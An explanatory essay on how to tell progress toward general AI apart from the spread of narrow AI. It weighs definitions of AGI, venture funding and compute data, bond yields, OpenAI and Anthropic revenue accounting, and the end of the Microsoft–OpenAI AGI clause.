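# Measuring Progress Toward General AI and the Spread of Narrow AI

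## What narrow and general AI mean, and what makes a metric informative

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI with roughly the breadth of human intellectual ability. Narrow AI, such as a spam filter, performs well only on the kind of task its developers built or trained it for. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting the next word across a very large body of text. They can then attempt almost anything a person can put into words, so people disagree about whether they are narrow or general.

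Since those models reached the public, investors, executives and researchers have cited venture funding, revenue, user numbers and test scores as signs that AGI is near. But many of these figures would also rise if specialised machine learning spread through the economy without any system becoming broader. How strongly a figure supports a claim about AGI depends on what "general" means and on how likely the figure was to rise without progress toward AGI.

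### Skill and breadth

A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any human, but does little else. Stockfish, a free chess program, beats every human player but cannot play draughts. By contrast, the first large language models wrote clumsily and got sums wrong, but the same program would draft a letter, translate a menu or try to explain a joke. The journalist Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, concludes that a system's level of intelligence is independent of its generality.

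*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) classifies AI systems on a grid of performance and generality. Performance, or depth, is how well a system does a given task compared with people, and generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen level of performance. From the "competent" level upward, the comparison is only with adults who already have the skill, so a program that writes English is compared with literate, fluent speakers.

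| Level of performance | Narrow examples | General examples, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Calculator software | People doing piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
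| Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman: better than everyone | Stockfish, the protein-structure program AlphaFold | None |

The grid does not count a calculator as AI, which is a matter of taste. Its strength is that it avoids ranking systems like AlphaFold and the ChatGPT of 2023 on a single scale. Such a ranking would make little sense, because AlphaFold was better than the world's top scientists at its one job, while ChatGPT was mediocre at a great many jobs.

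However, the definition of generality counts tasks above a threshold, so greater skill can register as greater breadth. Suppose a system beats an unskilled person on 100 tasks and the median skilled adult on 30 of them. Its breadth is 100 or 30, depending on the threshold. If the next version beats the median skilled adult on another 20 of those tasks, its breadth at that level rises from 30 to 50, although it attempts nothing new. Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks to include or what share of them a system must pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, finds that the link between percentiles and levels is also underspecified, and notes that the choice of benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) remains tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework.

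A more practical way to spot a narrow system is to change its task a little and see whether it still works. Ben Goertzel, the researcher who did most to spread the term AGI, observes in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that people usually have to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system after such a change. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs tests of how well AI learns, gives the example of programs that have beaten people at poker, chess and Go, and says researchers had to design and build a new system for each game. This is slightly overstated, because DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. However, it still needed a separately trained network for each game, and the chess network was no use at Go. AlphaZero's generality was therefore limited and lay almost entirely in its learning method.

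This test is hard to apply to language models, since their basic training is also a single task, predicting the next word. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argued to Musser that this task is a special case because doing it well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. If he is right, a system can be trained on one task without being narrow, and evaluators should examine what the finished system can do.

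### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races between countries with self-replicating factories. Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. Their ability to replace people mattered because, if machines could run a mine or plan a battle, the supply of people would no longer limit how fast a country could arm.

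The researchers who made the term popular had not read Gubrud's paper. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the provisional title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for suggestions. His former employee Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, gives 2001.

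Goertzel had two objections to the existing phrase "strong AI". Its natural opposite is "weak AI", a needlessly disparaging term for a system like Deep Blue, which had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether computers have minds. "General" also appealed because it recalled the g factor, the single quantity that many psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Goertzel conceded that the word was imperfect, because no real system will ever be totally general.

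The new term was a reaction to AI research on specific problems. Wang's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), an online introduction that is still updated, describes how mainstream AI moved from general-purpose systems to special-purpose solutions in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the original goal had proved so hard. Wang writes that many in the AGI community see AGI as simply the original AI, with the "G" added to set it apart from problem-specific work. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a similar account in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, describing frustration with projects like Deep Blue that mastered one task. *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007), the book that came out of those emails, distinguishes the field from "run-of-the-mill" AI research by its explicit aim of engineering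 general intelligence in the short term.

Not every researcher liked having their work treated as run of the mill. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, told Scientific American that the term was a pejorative, and that many of the supposedly limited projects, including game-playing, later helped to advance machine intelligence. "AGI" began as a label for what a group of researchers were trying to do, which didn't require a test for whether they had succeeded. Companies and forecasters now use the same word for an event with a date, so they need a criterion for deciding when it has happened.

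### The definitions behind the metrics

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...", and a contract with Microsoft later tied the term to profit. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defines it as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans, an idea taken from the AI researcher François Chollet's theory of intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. Burnell and colleagues use a different list of ten areas and propose comparing each system with a sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

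A system can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. One trained on examples of every office task might satisfy OpenAI's definition yet learn anything unfamiliar far more slowly than a person does. ARC Prize rejects the economic definition as a measure of intelligence for roughly this reason. A system could also match an educated adult in every area of cognition and still be unable to do most paid work, which relies on specialised know-how. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and state that their score does not directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy.

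Morris and colleagues raise a different problem with the economic definition. AI produces economic value only after it is deployed, meaning used in products and organisations, and law or custom can delay deployment for years. They would count a system as AGI once it had demonstrated the required ability, even if nobody had deployed it, so they would treat revenue as indirect evidence at best.

Even specialists have used "general" in several senses. Wang distinguishes systems that can solve all the problems humans can solve from systems that have the potential to solve any problem, given the right experience. A list of human tasks suits the first sense, while the second calls for a test of learning. People seldom specify which they mean. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither OpenAI's president nor Nvidia's chief executive gave a definition or a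 test when they announced in September 2026 that AGI was here.

### Three explanations for a rising number

Suppose spending on AI doubles in a year. One explanation is that systems are becoming more general, so buyers are paying for kinds of work no earlier system could do.

Narrow systems are also spreading. More banks install fraud detectors, more hospitals buy software that reads scans, and more shops add recommendation engines, but none of these products does anything outside its own job. The label "AI" makes this hard to see in a total, which can grow without any one kind of system getting broader. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists what the term covers: protein-structure prediction, game playing, machine translation, transcription, recommendation, face matching, the generation of text and images, and more. Bender regards this grouping as part of the marketing, because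 it suggests that one technology does all of it.

The remaining explanation is that companies are selling a general model for a few narrow uses. An airline might license a large language model only to answer questions about refunds. Its records would look just like those of a company using a purpose-built refund program, although the model could also translate the contract or debug the website. In this case, revenue and user counts rise because of sales effort, lower prices or better packaging, and the model itself may not have changed.

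Narrow systems may be spreading, general models may be sold for narrow uses, and models may be becoming more general. All three are probably happening at once, but each should leave different evidence. If narrow systems are spreading, money should go to many separate products, each with its own training data and engineers. If general models are being sold for narrow uses, a few models should underlie unrelated products. If models are becoming more general, new ones should succeed at kinds of tasks that earlier models failed and that nobody trained the new ones to do. Total funding and adoption figures don't capture these details.

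Slow adoption is also poor evidence that a system is narrow. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) draws on research into general-purpose technologies to argue that generality alone does not transform a society. The technology must also keep improving, spread through most of the economy and lead to complementary inventions.

### Weighing a metric with a likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how well an observation separates two explanations. It is the probability of the observation if one explanation holds, divided by its probability if the rival holds. A ratio of 1 means that the observation is useless for choosing between them. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

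odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone considers two of the explanations equally likely, that systems are becoming more general and that narrow systems are spreading, and ignores any others for simplicity. The probabilities below are chosen to show the arithmetic and are not estimated from data.

| Observation | Probability if systems are becoming more general | Probability if narrow systems are spreading | Likelihood ratio | Belief in growing generality, starting from 50% |
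|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding surges | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.14 | 53% |
| Funding does not surge | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 40% |
| A system succeeds on unseen kinds of task | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 86% |
| No system succeeds on them | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 31% |

If generality is growing, a funding surge is very likely (0.8), more so than success on unseen kinds of task (0.6). But the surge raises the belief that generality is growing by only three points, because investors would probably have put as much money into profitable narrow products even if it were not. A sceptic who began at 10% would move to 11% after seeing the surge, or to 40% after seeing the success.

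A lot of weak evidence is a poor substitute for strong evidence. On these numbers, it would take fourteen independent funding surges to outweigh one success on unseen tasks. Real surges are not independent, because a large funding round pays for computing and salespeople, these bring in revenue, and the revenue attracts the next round. Treating the three figures as separate pieces of evidence therefore means counting much of the same thing three times.

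The strong result is also fragile, because it depends almost entirely on the assumption that a narrow system would pass with a probability of only 0.1. ARC Prize warns that developers with unlimited training data can train a system to a high level of skill, which hides how well it copes with anything new. If the supposedly unseen tasks resemble the training material, a narrow system might pass with probability 0.4. The ratio then drops from 6 to 1.5, and the same test score raises the belief to only 60% instead of 86%.

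A single good score also doesn't show that AI is becoming more general, because a model that was already general but sold for narrow uses would score well too. To tell the difference, researchers have to give successive models the same unfamiliar tasks under the same conditions and see whether the newer models can do kinds of task that the older ones could not.

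## Investment and venture funding

Investors put $344.7 billion into privately held AI companies in 2025, 127.5% more than in 2024, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). HumanX's *AI companies collectively pulled in $211 billion in 2025* (2026), which uses data from the market-intelligence firm Crunchbase, gives a much lower total for the same year. Funding totals depend heavily on what their compilers count, and these two differ by about $134 billion, more than Stanford HAI's total for all of 2023 ($104.3 billion).

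### Who counts as an AI company

Stanford HAI gets its investment data from the analytics firm Quid. According to Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2026), Quid finds AI companies by searching for keywords in company descriptions and on company websites, and the data cover those that raised more than $1.5 million. A company above that threshold could therefore be counted because its website mentions AI, even if its product doesn't depend on it. The search also can't establish whether a company's AI system is narrow or general.

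According to Our World in Data, Quid tracks more than eight million companies and takes some of its records from Crunchbase. The two firms probably reach such different totals because they include different companies and kinds of financing.

The trackers also disagree about 2026. *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (Financial News, 2026) reports the accounting firm KPMG's count of $170.9 billion for venture capital of every kind. Crunchbase counted $159 billion for the same quarter, of which AI companies took $102 billion, or 64%, according to *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (International Business Times, 2026). *Global VC Hits $698B Through Q3* (Dominguez, 2026) gives a figure of 82.7%. Either percentage could be reported as "AI's share of venture capital", but the second covers only American deals from January to September.

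### Deals, buildings and promises

Venture funding pays for shares in young private companies. Stanford HAI's "private investment" also includes other private financing, such as private equity. Its "corporate investment" adds acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings, and totaled $581.7 billion in 2025, including $214.4 billion in mergers and acquisitions. When OpenAI bought IO, the designer Jony Ive's hardware company, for $6.5 billion, the payment went to IO's owners rather than toward chips or experiments.

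The private-investment data exclude listed companies, internal research, capital expenditure and public funding, according to Our World in Data. They therefore omit Google's spending on its Gemini models, even though Google is one of the leading developers of general models. Leaving out public money also distorts comparisons between countries. By Stanford HAI's figures, Colorado attracted more private AI investment in 2025 ($19 billion) than China ($12.4 billion). However, Chinese state-backed funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

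The big cloud companies report data-centre spending as capital expenditure, together with spending on offices and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. Stanford HAI puts Google's capital expenditure for 2025 at more than $150 billion. This looks too high, since Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors in October 2025 to expect $91 billion to $93 billion.

Announced commitments are an even looser measure of investment. In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX announced that they planned to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion in the Stargate data-centre project by 2029. In September 2025, OpenAI signed a $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle that runs for five years from 2027. That averages $60 billion a year, compared with the $16.3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on computing in 2025. Counting the contract as 2025 investment would include future payments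 that OpenAI can make only if it grows enormously.

The same dollar can also be counted in several totals. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, the laboratory spends it on renting computers from that company, and the company spends it on a data centre. The money is then counted as venture funding, cloud revenue and capital expenditure, although it has paid for only one $10 billion data centre. 虎嗅网's *资本即产能* (2026), a Chinese analysis of American venture capital, describes cloud companies using investments to secure long-term cloud contracts. It puts corporate investors' share of American AI venture deals at 87.9% by value, although such figures often count the full value of any round that a corporation joins. The chipmaker Nvidia made more than $40 billion of AI equity investments in the first four months of 2026.

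### Where the money goes

Stanford HAI divides private investment into 25 focus areas, which the table below combines into broader groups.

| Focus area | Private investment, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure, models, research and governance | $143.2 billion | 42% |
| Data management and processing | $31.6 billion | 9% |
| Cloud computing and semiconductors | $14.7 billion | 4% |
| AI agents | $8.0 billion | 2% |
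| Twenty other areas, including health care, drugs, vehicles, law and retail | $111.5 billion | 32% |
| Outside the 25 areas | $35.7 billion | 10% |

The largest category combines model developers with computing infrastructure companies, so the table doesn't show how much funding went to each. HumanX reports that 40% of funding went to developers of foundation models, the large general models that other companies build products on. If that share refers to Crunchbase's total for 2025, these developers received about $84 billion.

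Investment in applications is even harder to classify as general or narrow AI. A legal start-up might have trained its own program to sort contracts, or be reselling a general model with a new interface. Anysphere, which raised $2.3 billion in November 2025, sells the coding assistant Cursor and has relied heavily on other companies' general models.

Funding became much more concentrated in 2026. Riley (2026), in *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion in six months, or 43% of global venture funding. That is more than twice the estimate above for all foundation-model developers in 2025. Narrow systems also attracted large sums. 虎嗅网 lists the driverless-taxi company Waymo among five companies whose deals made up 73% of American venture funding in the first quarter.

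Funding for computing capacity was more prominent in the third quarter. The data-centre, semiconductor and energy sectors each raised at least $10 billion, and Crusoe, a data-centre company, raised $3.9 billion. A record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more. Total venture funding still fell by 25% from the second quarter. That drop was smaller than the $65 billion Anthropic raised in a single round in May, so the quarterly trend depended largely on whether one company was raising money.

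Two companies selling general models received 43% of the money, which would be unlikely if the boom consisted only of narrow products spreading. However, the figures can't show whether each new model is more general than the last or investors just expect existing models to sell well.

Investors can back an AI laboratory without thinking AGI is likely. Suppose a fund sees a 5% chance that a laboratory will return fifty times the fund's money and a 95% chance that it will return nothing. The expected return is 2.5 times the stake, so the fund might invest even though it believes the laboratory will probably fail. Another investor might dismiss AGI and buy the same shares because coding assistants are a good business. Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion after its May round is compatible with both beliefs.

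### From dollars to computing to capability

Corporate AI investment does not closely track computing power, which weakens the common argument that more investment buys more computing and so produces more capable models. According to Stanford HAI, total corporate AI investment was $253.3 billion in 2022 and $253.0 billion in 2024, while the computing power behind notable AI models grew about 3.3-fold a year, which compounds to roughly elevenfold over the two years. Improved chips explain part of the difference. The investment total also leaves out the capital expenditure of the companies that own most of the large data centres.

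Laboratories use much of their computing to serve customers. Stanford HAI's report includes Epoch AI estimates that divide computing costs between research and development (R&D) and inference, which means running finished models. OpenAI spent about $5.8 billion on computing in 2024, including $4 billion on R&D. In 2025 it spent $16.3 billion, split almost equally between the two, so total spending nearly tripled while R&D spending only about doubled. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion in 2025, roughly $4.1 billion on R&D and $2.7 billion on inference. The estimates are based on public reporting, and outsiders have had little access to the companies' own records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how laboratories allocate their computing as one of three regular measures of progress.

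The link between training compute and capability is weaker than many people assumed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training.

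By a rough calculation, such a training run needs only a small share of the investment. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If it achieves 40% of that in practice and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Anthropic's R&D computing budget for 2025 would have covered about 30 such runs, and the $65 billion from its May 2026 round would cover more than 400. Most of the money must therefore go on other things, including experiments, staff and serving customers.

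Kaplan's figures come from one company, Anthropic, and describe most of its models, not all. In a LessWrong reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov wrote that Kaplan's statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. Rivals may also need more computing than Anthropic to reach the same capability. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

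Better algorithms aren't free, either. Researchers discover them by running experiments, and experiments need computing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this model:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D computing)^0.45

If a laboratory doubles its R&D computing and keeps its research labour, human or AI, fixed, progress becomes 2^0.45, or about 1.37, times as fast. Ten times the computing makes progress only about 2.8 times as fast, because the same researchers have to design enough experiments to use it.

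METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI itself accounted for 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli applies the model to this estimate and argues that if AI made the researchers more productive, Anthropic had good reason to buy them more computing, which accounts for part of the acceleration. On this calculation, AI's share falls below half. Investment therefore still matters a good deal, and Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But investment affects progress through experiments, and their results cannot be inferred from total funding.

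Some laboratory leaders want to measure capability more directly than spending does. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before later training. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in response, but noted that loss doesn't reflect what models learn in later training. A laboratory can lower its loss through better algorithms without spending more, so loss can show progress that spending figures would not show.

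### Two earlier booms

Funding has surged before without any system becoming general. In the 1980s, companies bought expert systems, programs that applied rules drawn from interviews with specialists. The best known, XCON, could only choose the components for orders of computers from Digital Equipment Corporation, but it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, according to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Many AI companies then failed to deliver what they had promised, and funding collapsed.

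The next boom came after deep learning, a way of training many-layered neural networks, succeeded at recognising images in 2012. Corporate AI investment rose from $14.6 billion in 2013 to $103.3 billion in 2019, according to Stanford HAI. Products from those years included face recognition, speech transcription and software for reading medical scans. Most did one kind of task, and even in 2023 Morris and colleagues rated no general system above "emerging".

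Some of the companies in that boom may hardly have used AI. In 2019 the London investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed 2,830 European companies classified as AI start-ups and found no evidence that AI was material to the product in about 40% of them. Third parties, rather than the founders, had often applied the label. But the firm also found that start-ups with the AI label raised 15% to 50% more per round than other software companies, which gave founders little reason to correct the mistake. Quid's keyword searches could also misclassify companies in this way.

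AI investment fell by 44%, from $360.7 billion in 2021 to $201.0 billion in 2023, while publicly available models were becoming more general. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the much more capable GPT-4 four months later. This mismatch makes investment a questionable gauge of progress. Rising interest rates and a slump in technology shares are a more plausible cause of the fall in investment than disappointment with AI.

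These episodes support the 0.7 probability used in the earlier worked example for a funding surge when only narrow systems are spreading. If anything, 0.7 might be too low. But two booms are a small sample, and neither had so much of its money going to two developers of general models.

### Interest rates as a forecast

Funding reflects the hopes of a fairly small group of investors. The government bond market is much larger, and its prices might combine the views of people with no stake in an AI company. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that bond prices can help forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that greatly accelerates economic growth or causes human extinction.

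Their mechanism relies on people's wish to smooth their consumption over time. Someone who expects to be far richer in twenty years has less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Someone who expects to be dead has little reason to save either. In both cases lenders become scarcer and borrowers more numerous, so real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, should rise. A simplified version of the standard formula is:

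real interest rate ≈ impatience + (dislike of uneven consumption × expected growth) + annual risk of extinction

If people discount the future by 1% a year, have a coefficient of 1 for aversion to uneven consumption, expect growth of 2% and face no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 30%, it would be about 31%. In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues observed that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

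Low interest rates are much stronger evidence against a confident expectation of transformative AI than against a moderate one. Investors will pay about a fraction p less for a bond that pays one inflation-adjusted dollar in 30 years if they see a probability p that the dollar will be almost worthless to them, because they will be either immensely rich or dead. This discount adds −ln(1 − p) ÷ 30 to the bond's annual yield. A 20% probability adds only 0.7 percentage points, which the effects of inflation and government borrowing could easily obscure. A 50% probability adds 2.3 points, and an 80% probability adds 5.4.

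The proposed link between transformative AI and higher interest rates has also drawn objections. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that economic growth can mean better goods and entirely new ones, as well as more of the same. If a dollar in 2050 could buy an extra decade of healthy life, people might save more today, and interest rates would fall. The argument that fear of extinction would raise rates has a different weakness. People who borrow heavily to enjoy the last years before a catastrophe will be left deeply in debt if it doesn't happen, and many who fear one would rather keep their savings in case they survive.

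*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete for wealth because being rich when transformative AI arrives will give them an additional advantage. They accept lower returns on productive capital to get it, and interest rates rise well before the breakthrough. The direction of this effect matches Chow and colleagues' result, but the competition weakens the connection between interest rates and expected growth, so an observer can't easily use a given rate to estimate when transformative AI will arrive.

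Bond yields around the release of major AI models offer a more direct test. If traders thought each release brought explosive growth or extinction closer, long-term yields should have risen. Around major releases in 2023 and 2024, yields on both government and corporate bonds typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. Under the original theory, this means traders had become less confident about growth or less worried about extreme outcomes. Under Marginal Revolution's alternative, the fall could mean they expected AI to produce wonderful things worth saving for. There were also few releases, and other economic news in the same weeks may also have affected yields.

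Yields have since risen, with ten-year US government bonds ending the third quarter of 2026 at 5.27%, according to 虎嗅网. But that figure includes expected inflation, and it followed an increase in the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Data-centre construction may also be raising yields by adding to demand for loans, which it would do even if every borrower expected AI to remain an ordinary technology.

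## Revenue, profit and the contract that defined AGI in dollars

Revenue looks like firmer evidence than funding because customers pay for what an AI company can sell them now, while investors pay for what it might become. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, investors in OpenAI and Anthropic treat annualised revenue as the clearest signal of demand. News outlets put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion in September 2026 and at about $50 billion in October, although the business had not shrunk.

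### What the revenue figures count

Annualised revenue takes the sales of a short period and projects them over a year. Recognised revenue is what a company enters in its accounts for services already delivered. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra, estimates the company's annualised revenue at $80 billion at the end of October 2026. Anthropic recognised only about $35 billion in the twelve months to September, according to figures in the same profile. The two numbers can both be right, because Anthropic was selling far more at the end of that year than at the start. But the larger one is a projection that depends on customers continuing to buy at October's rate, and many of them pay by usage and have made no commitment beyond the current year.

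The $20 billion gap in OpenAI's reported revenue had a different cause, which *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains with the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense (gross accounting). OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales (net accounting), so if the provider kept $30, OpenAI would record $70. American accounting rules allow both methods, and the choice depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

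The $70 billion included partner sales in full because investors had wanted a figure they could compare directly with Anthropic's. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) covers the correction. Sacra puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion in July and $80 billion in October, so in September OpenAI was roughly level with Anthropic on Anthropic's accounting method but well behind on its own. In August, Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026) put Anthropic more than 50% ahead. Some of that lead probably came from accounting, because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Fried, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, 2026).

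### Profit and loss at Anthropic

Anthropic published detailed accounts when it prepared to go public. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for July to September 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Whether the company made a profit depends on which costs are included.

| Measure, third quarter of 2026 | Result | Treatment of costs |
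|---|---|---|
| Adjusted operating profit | About $2.5 billion profit | Leaves out pay in shares and the cost of matching employees' donations |
| Operating result | $567 million loss | Includes both, along with computing and other running costs |
| Net result | $23.3 billion loss | Also includes $21.9 billion of changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments |

The operating loss followed a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that the company attributed the loss to $5 billion of computing bought under short-term agreements and $2 billion of donation matching. Short-term computing costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts, so Anthropic could improve its profit by signing longer contracts, without changing its models.

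The net loss is even less informative about AI. Convertible notes are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. When a company's valuation rises, the shares it may have to hand over become more valuable, and accountants record the increase as a loss. Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss was mainly a paper loss of this kind, caused by a rise in its valuation. Over the first nine months of the year, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

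Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but nobody suggests that its models got worse. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown largely to rivals, since OpenAI's Astra was impressive and users disliked several of Anthropic's own releases. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that demand is seasonally weak in the third quarter. If the main explanation is right, revenue reflected how good Anthropic's models were compared with the alternatives, so a laboratory can improve quickly and still lose sales to one that improves faster.

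Anthropic also estimated that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. With the same usage at the old prices, revenue would have grown by 52%. But customers would probably have used less at those prices, so the cuts cost the company somewhat less than $600 million.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

One contract used profit to define AGI. Microsoft began funding OpenAI in 2019 in return for rights to its technology, but their agreement contained an unusual exception for AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the programmer Willison (2026), follows the exception through seven years of announcements.

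In July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. The only public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's charter, which required systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's website later stated that its non-profit board would decide when a system qualified, so this first version of the contract relied on the board's opinion. OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early, since a declaration would free it from its largest backer, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute any declaration. The charter does not list the work that counts or specify a test that could have settled such a dispute.

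In December 2024, The Information described documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reportedly have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

The threshold was based on what OpenAI owed its backers, not on any estimate of how much a human-level system would earn. If the investors had negotiated half the return, AGI would have required half the profit. The criterion also did not include breadth, and a company can make that much profit without a general system. Alphabet made a net profit of about $100 billion in 2024 alone, mostly from Google's advertising. And a laboratory with a very general system might make little profit if several rivals had equally good ones and competition drove prices down to cost.

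The system only had to be able to generate the profit, so OpenAI might not have needed to earn it first. Someone would have had to forecast the system's sales, prices and running costs over many years, and the two companies would have had opposite interests in the forecast. The threshold protected Microsoft, which would keep its rights until it could at least foresee its return. It also gave OpenAI a financial way out of the agreement, and one very lucrative product would have met the threshold as well as a broadly capable one.

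In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). The new terms also reduced the consequences of verification. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. Verification would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights and the revenue-sharing arrangement. If it came before 2030, it would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods.

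The panel made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI out of self-interest, and the longer licence reduced what it would gain by doing so. OpenAI still stood to gain money at Microsoft's expense if the panel agreed that AGI had been reached. The announcement included no criteria for the panel to apply. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged but did not say what it was, so the panel might have been judging intelligence, profits or both.

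The trigger disappeared on 27 April 2026. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030, at the same percentage and up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so declaring AGI would no longer change the payments. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison and the Microsoft analyst Foley (2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*) both read the change as the end of the AGI clause.

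OpenAI and Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake and a strong reason to find a workable definition of AGI, but they eventually removed AGI from their payment terms. This is some evidence that the concept is hard to put into a contract, though not conclusive, because both companies had other reasons to renegotiate. OpenAI wanted to sell through any cloud provider, and under the new terms Microsoft no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

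### The case for counting sales

Revenue has advantages over test scores as a measure of progress, because a laboratory can train a model on questions that resemble a test but can't so easily fool a company that has to use the results. If a coding assistant produces programs that don't run, the buyer finds out within hours. Usage-based pricing makes the evidence stronger, because customers can stop paying at any time. Sacra reports that 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage and 21% from subscriptions.

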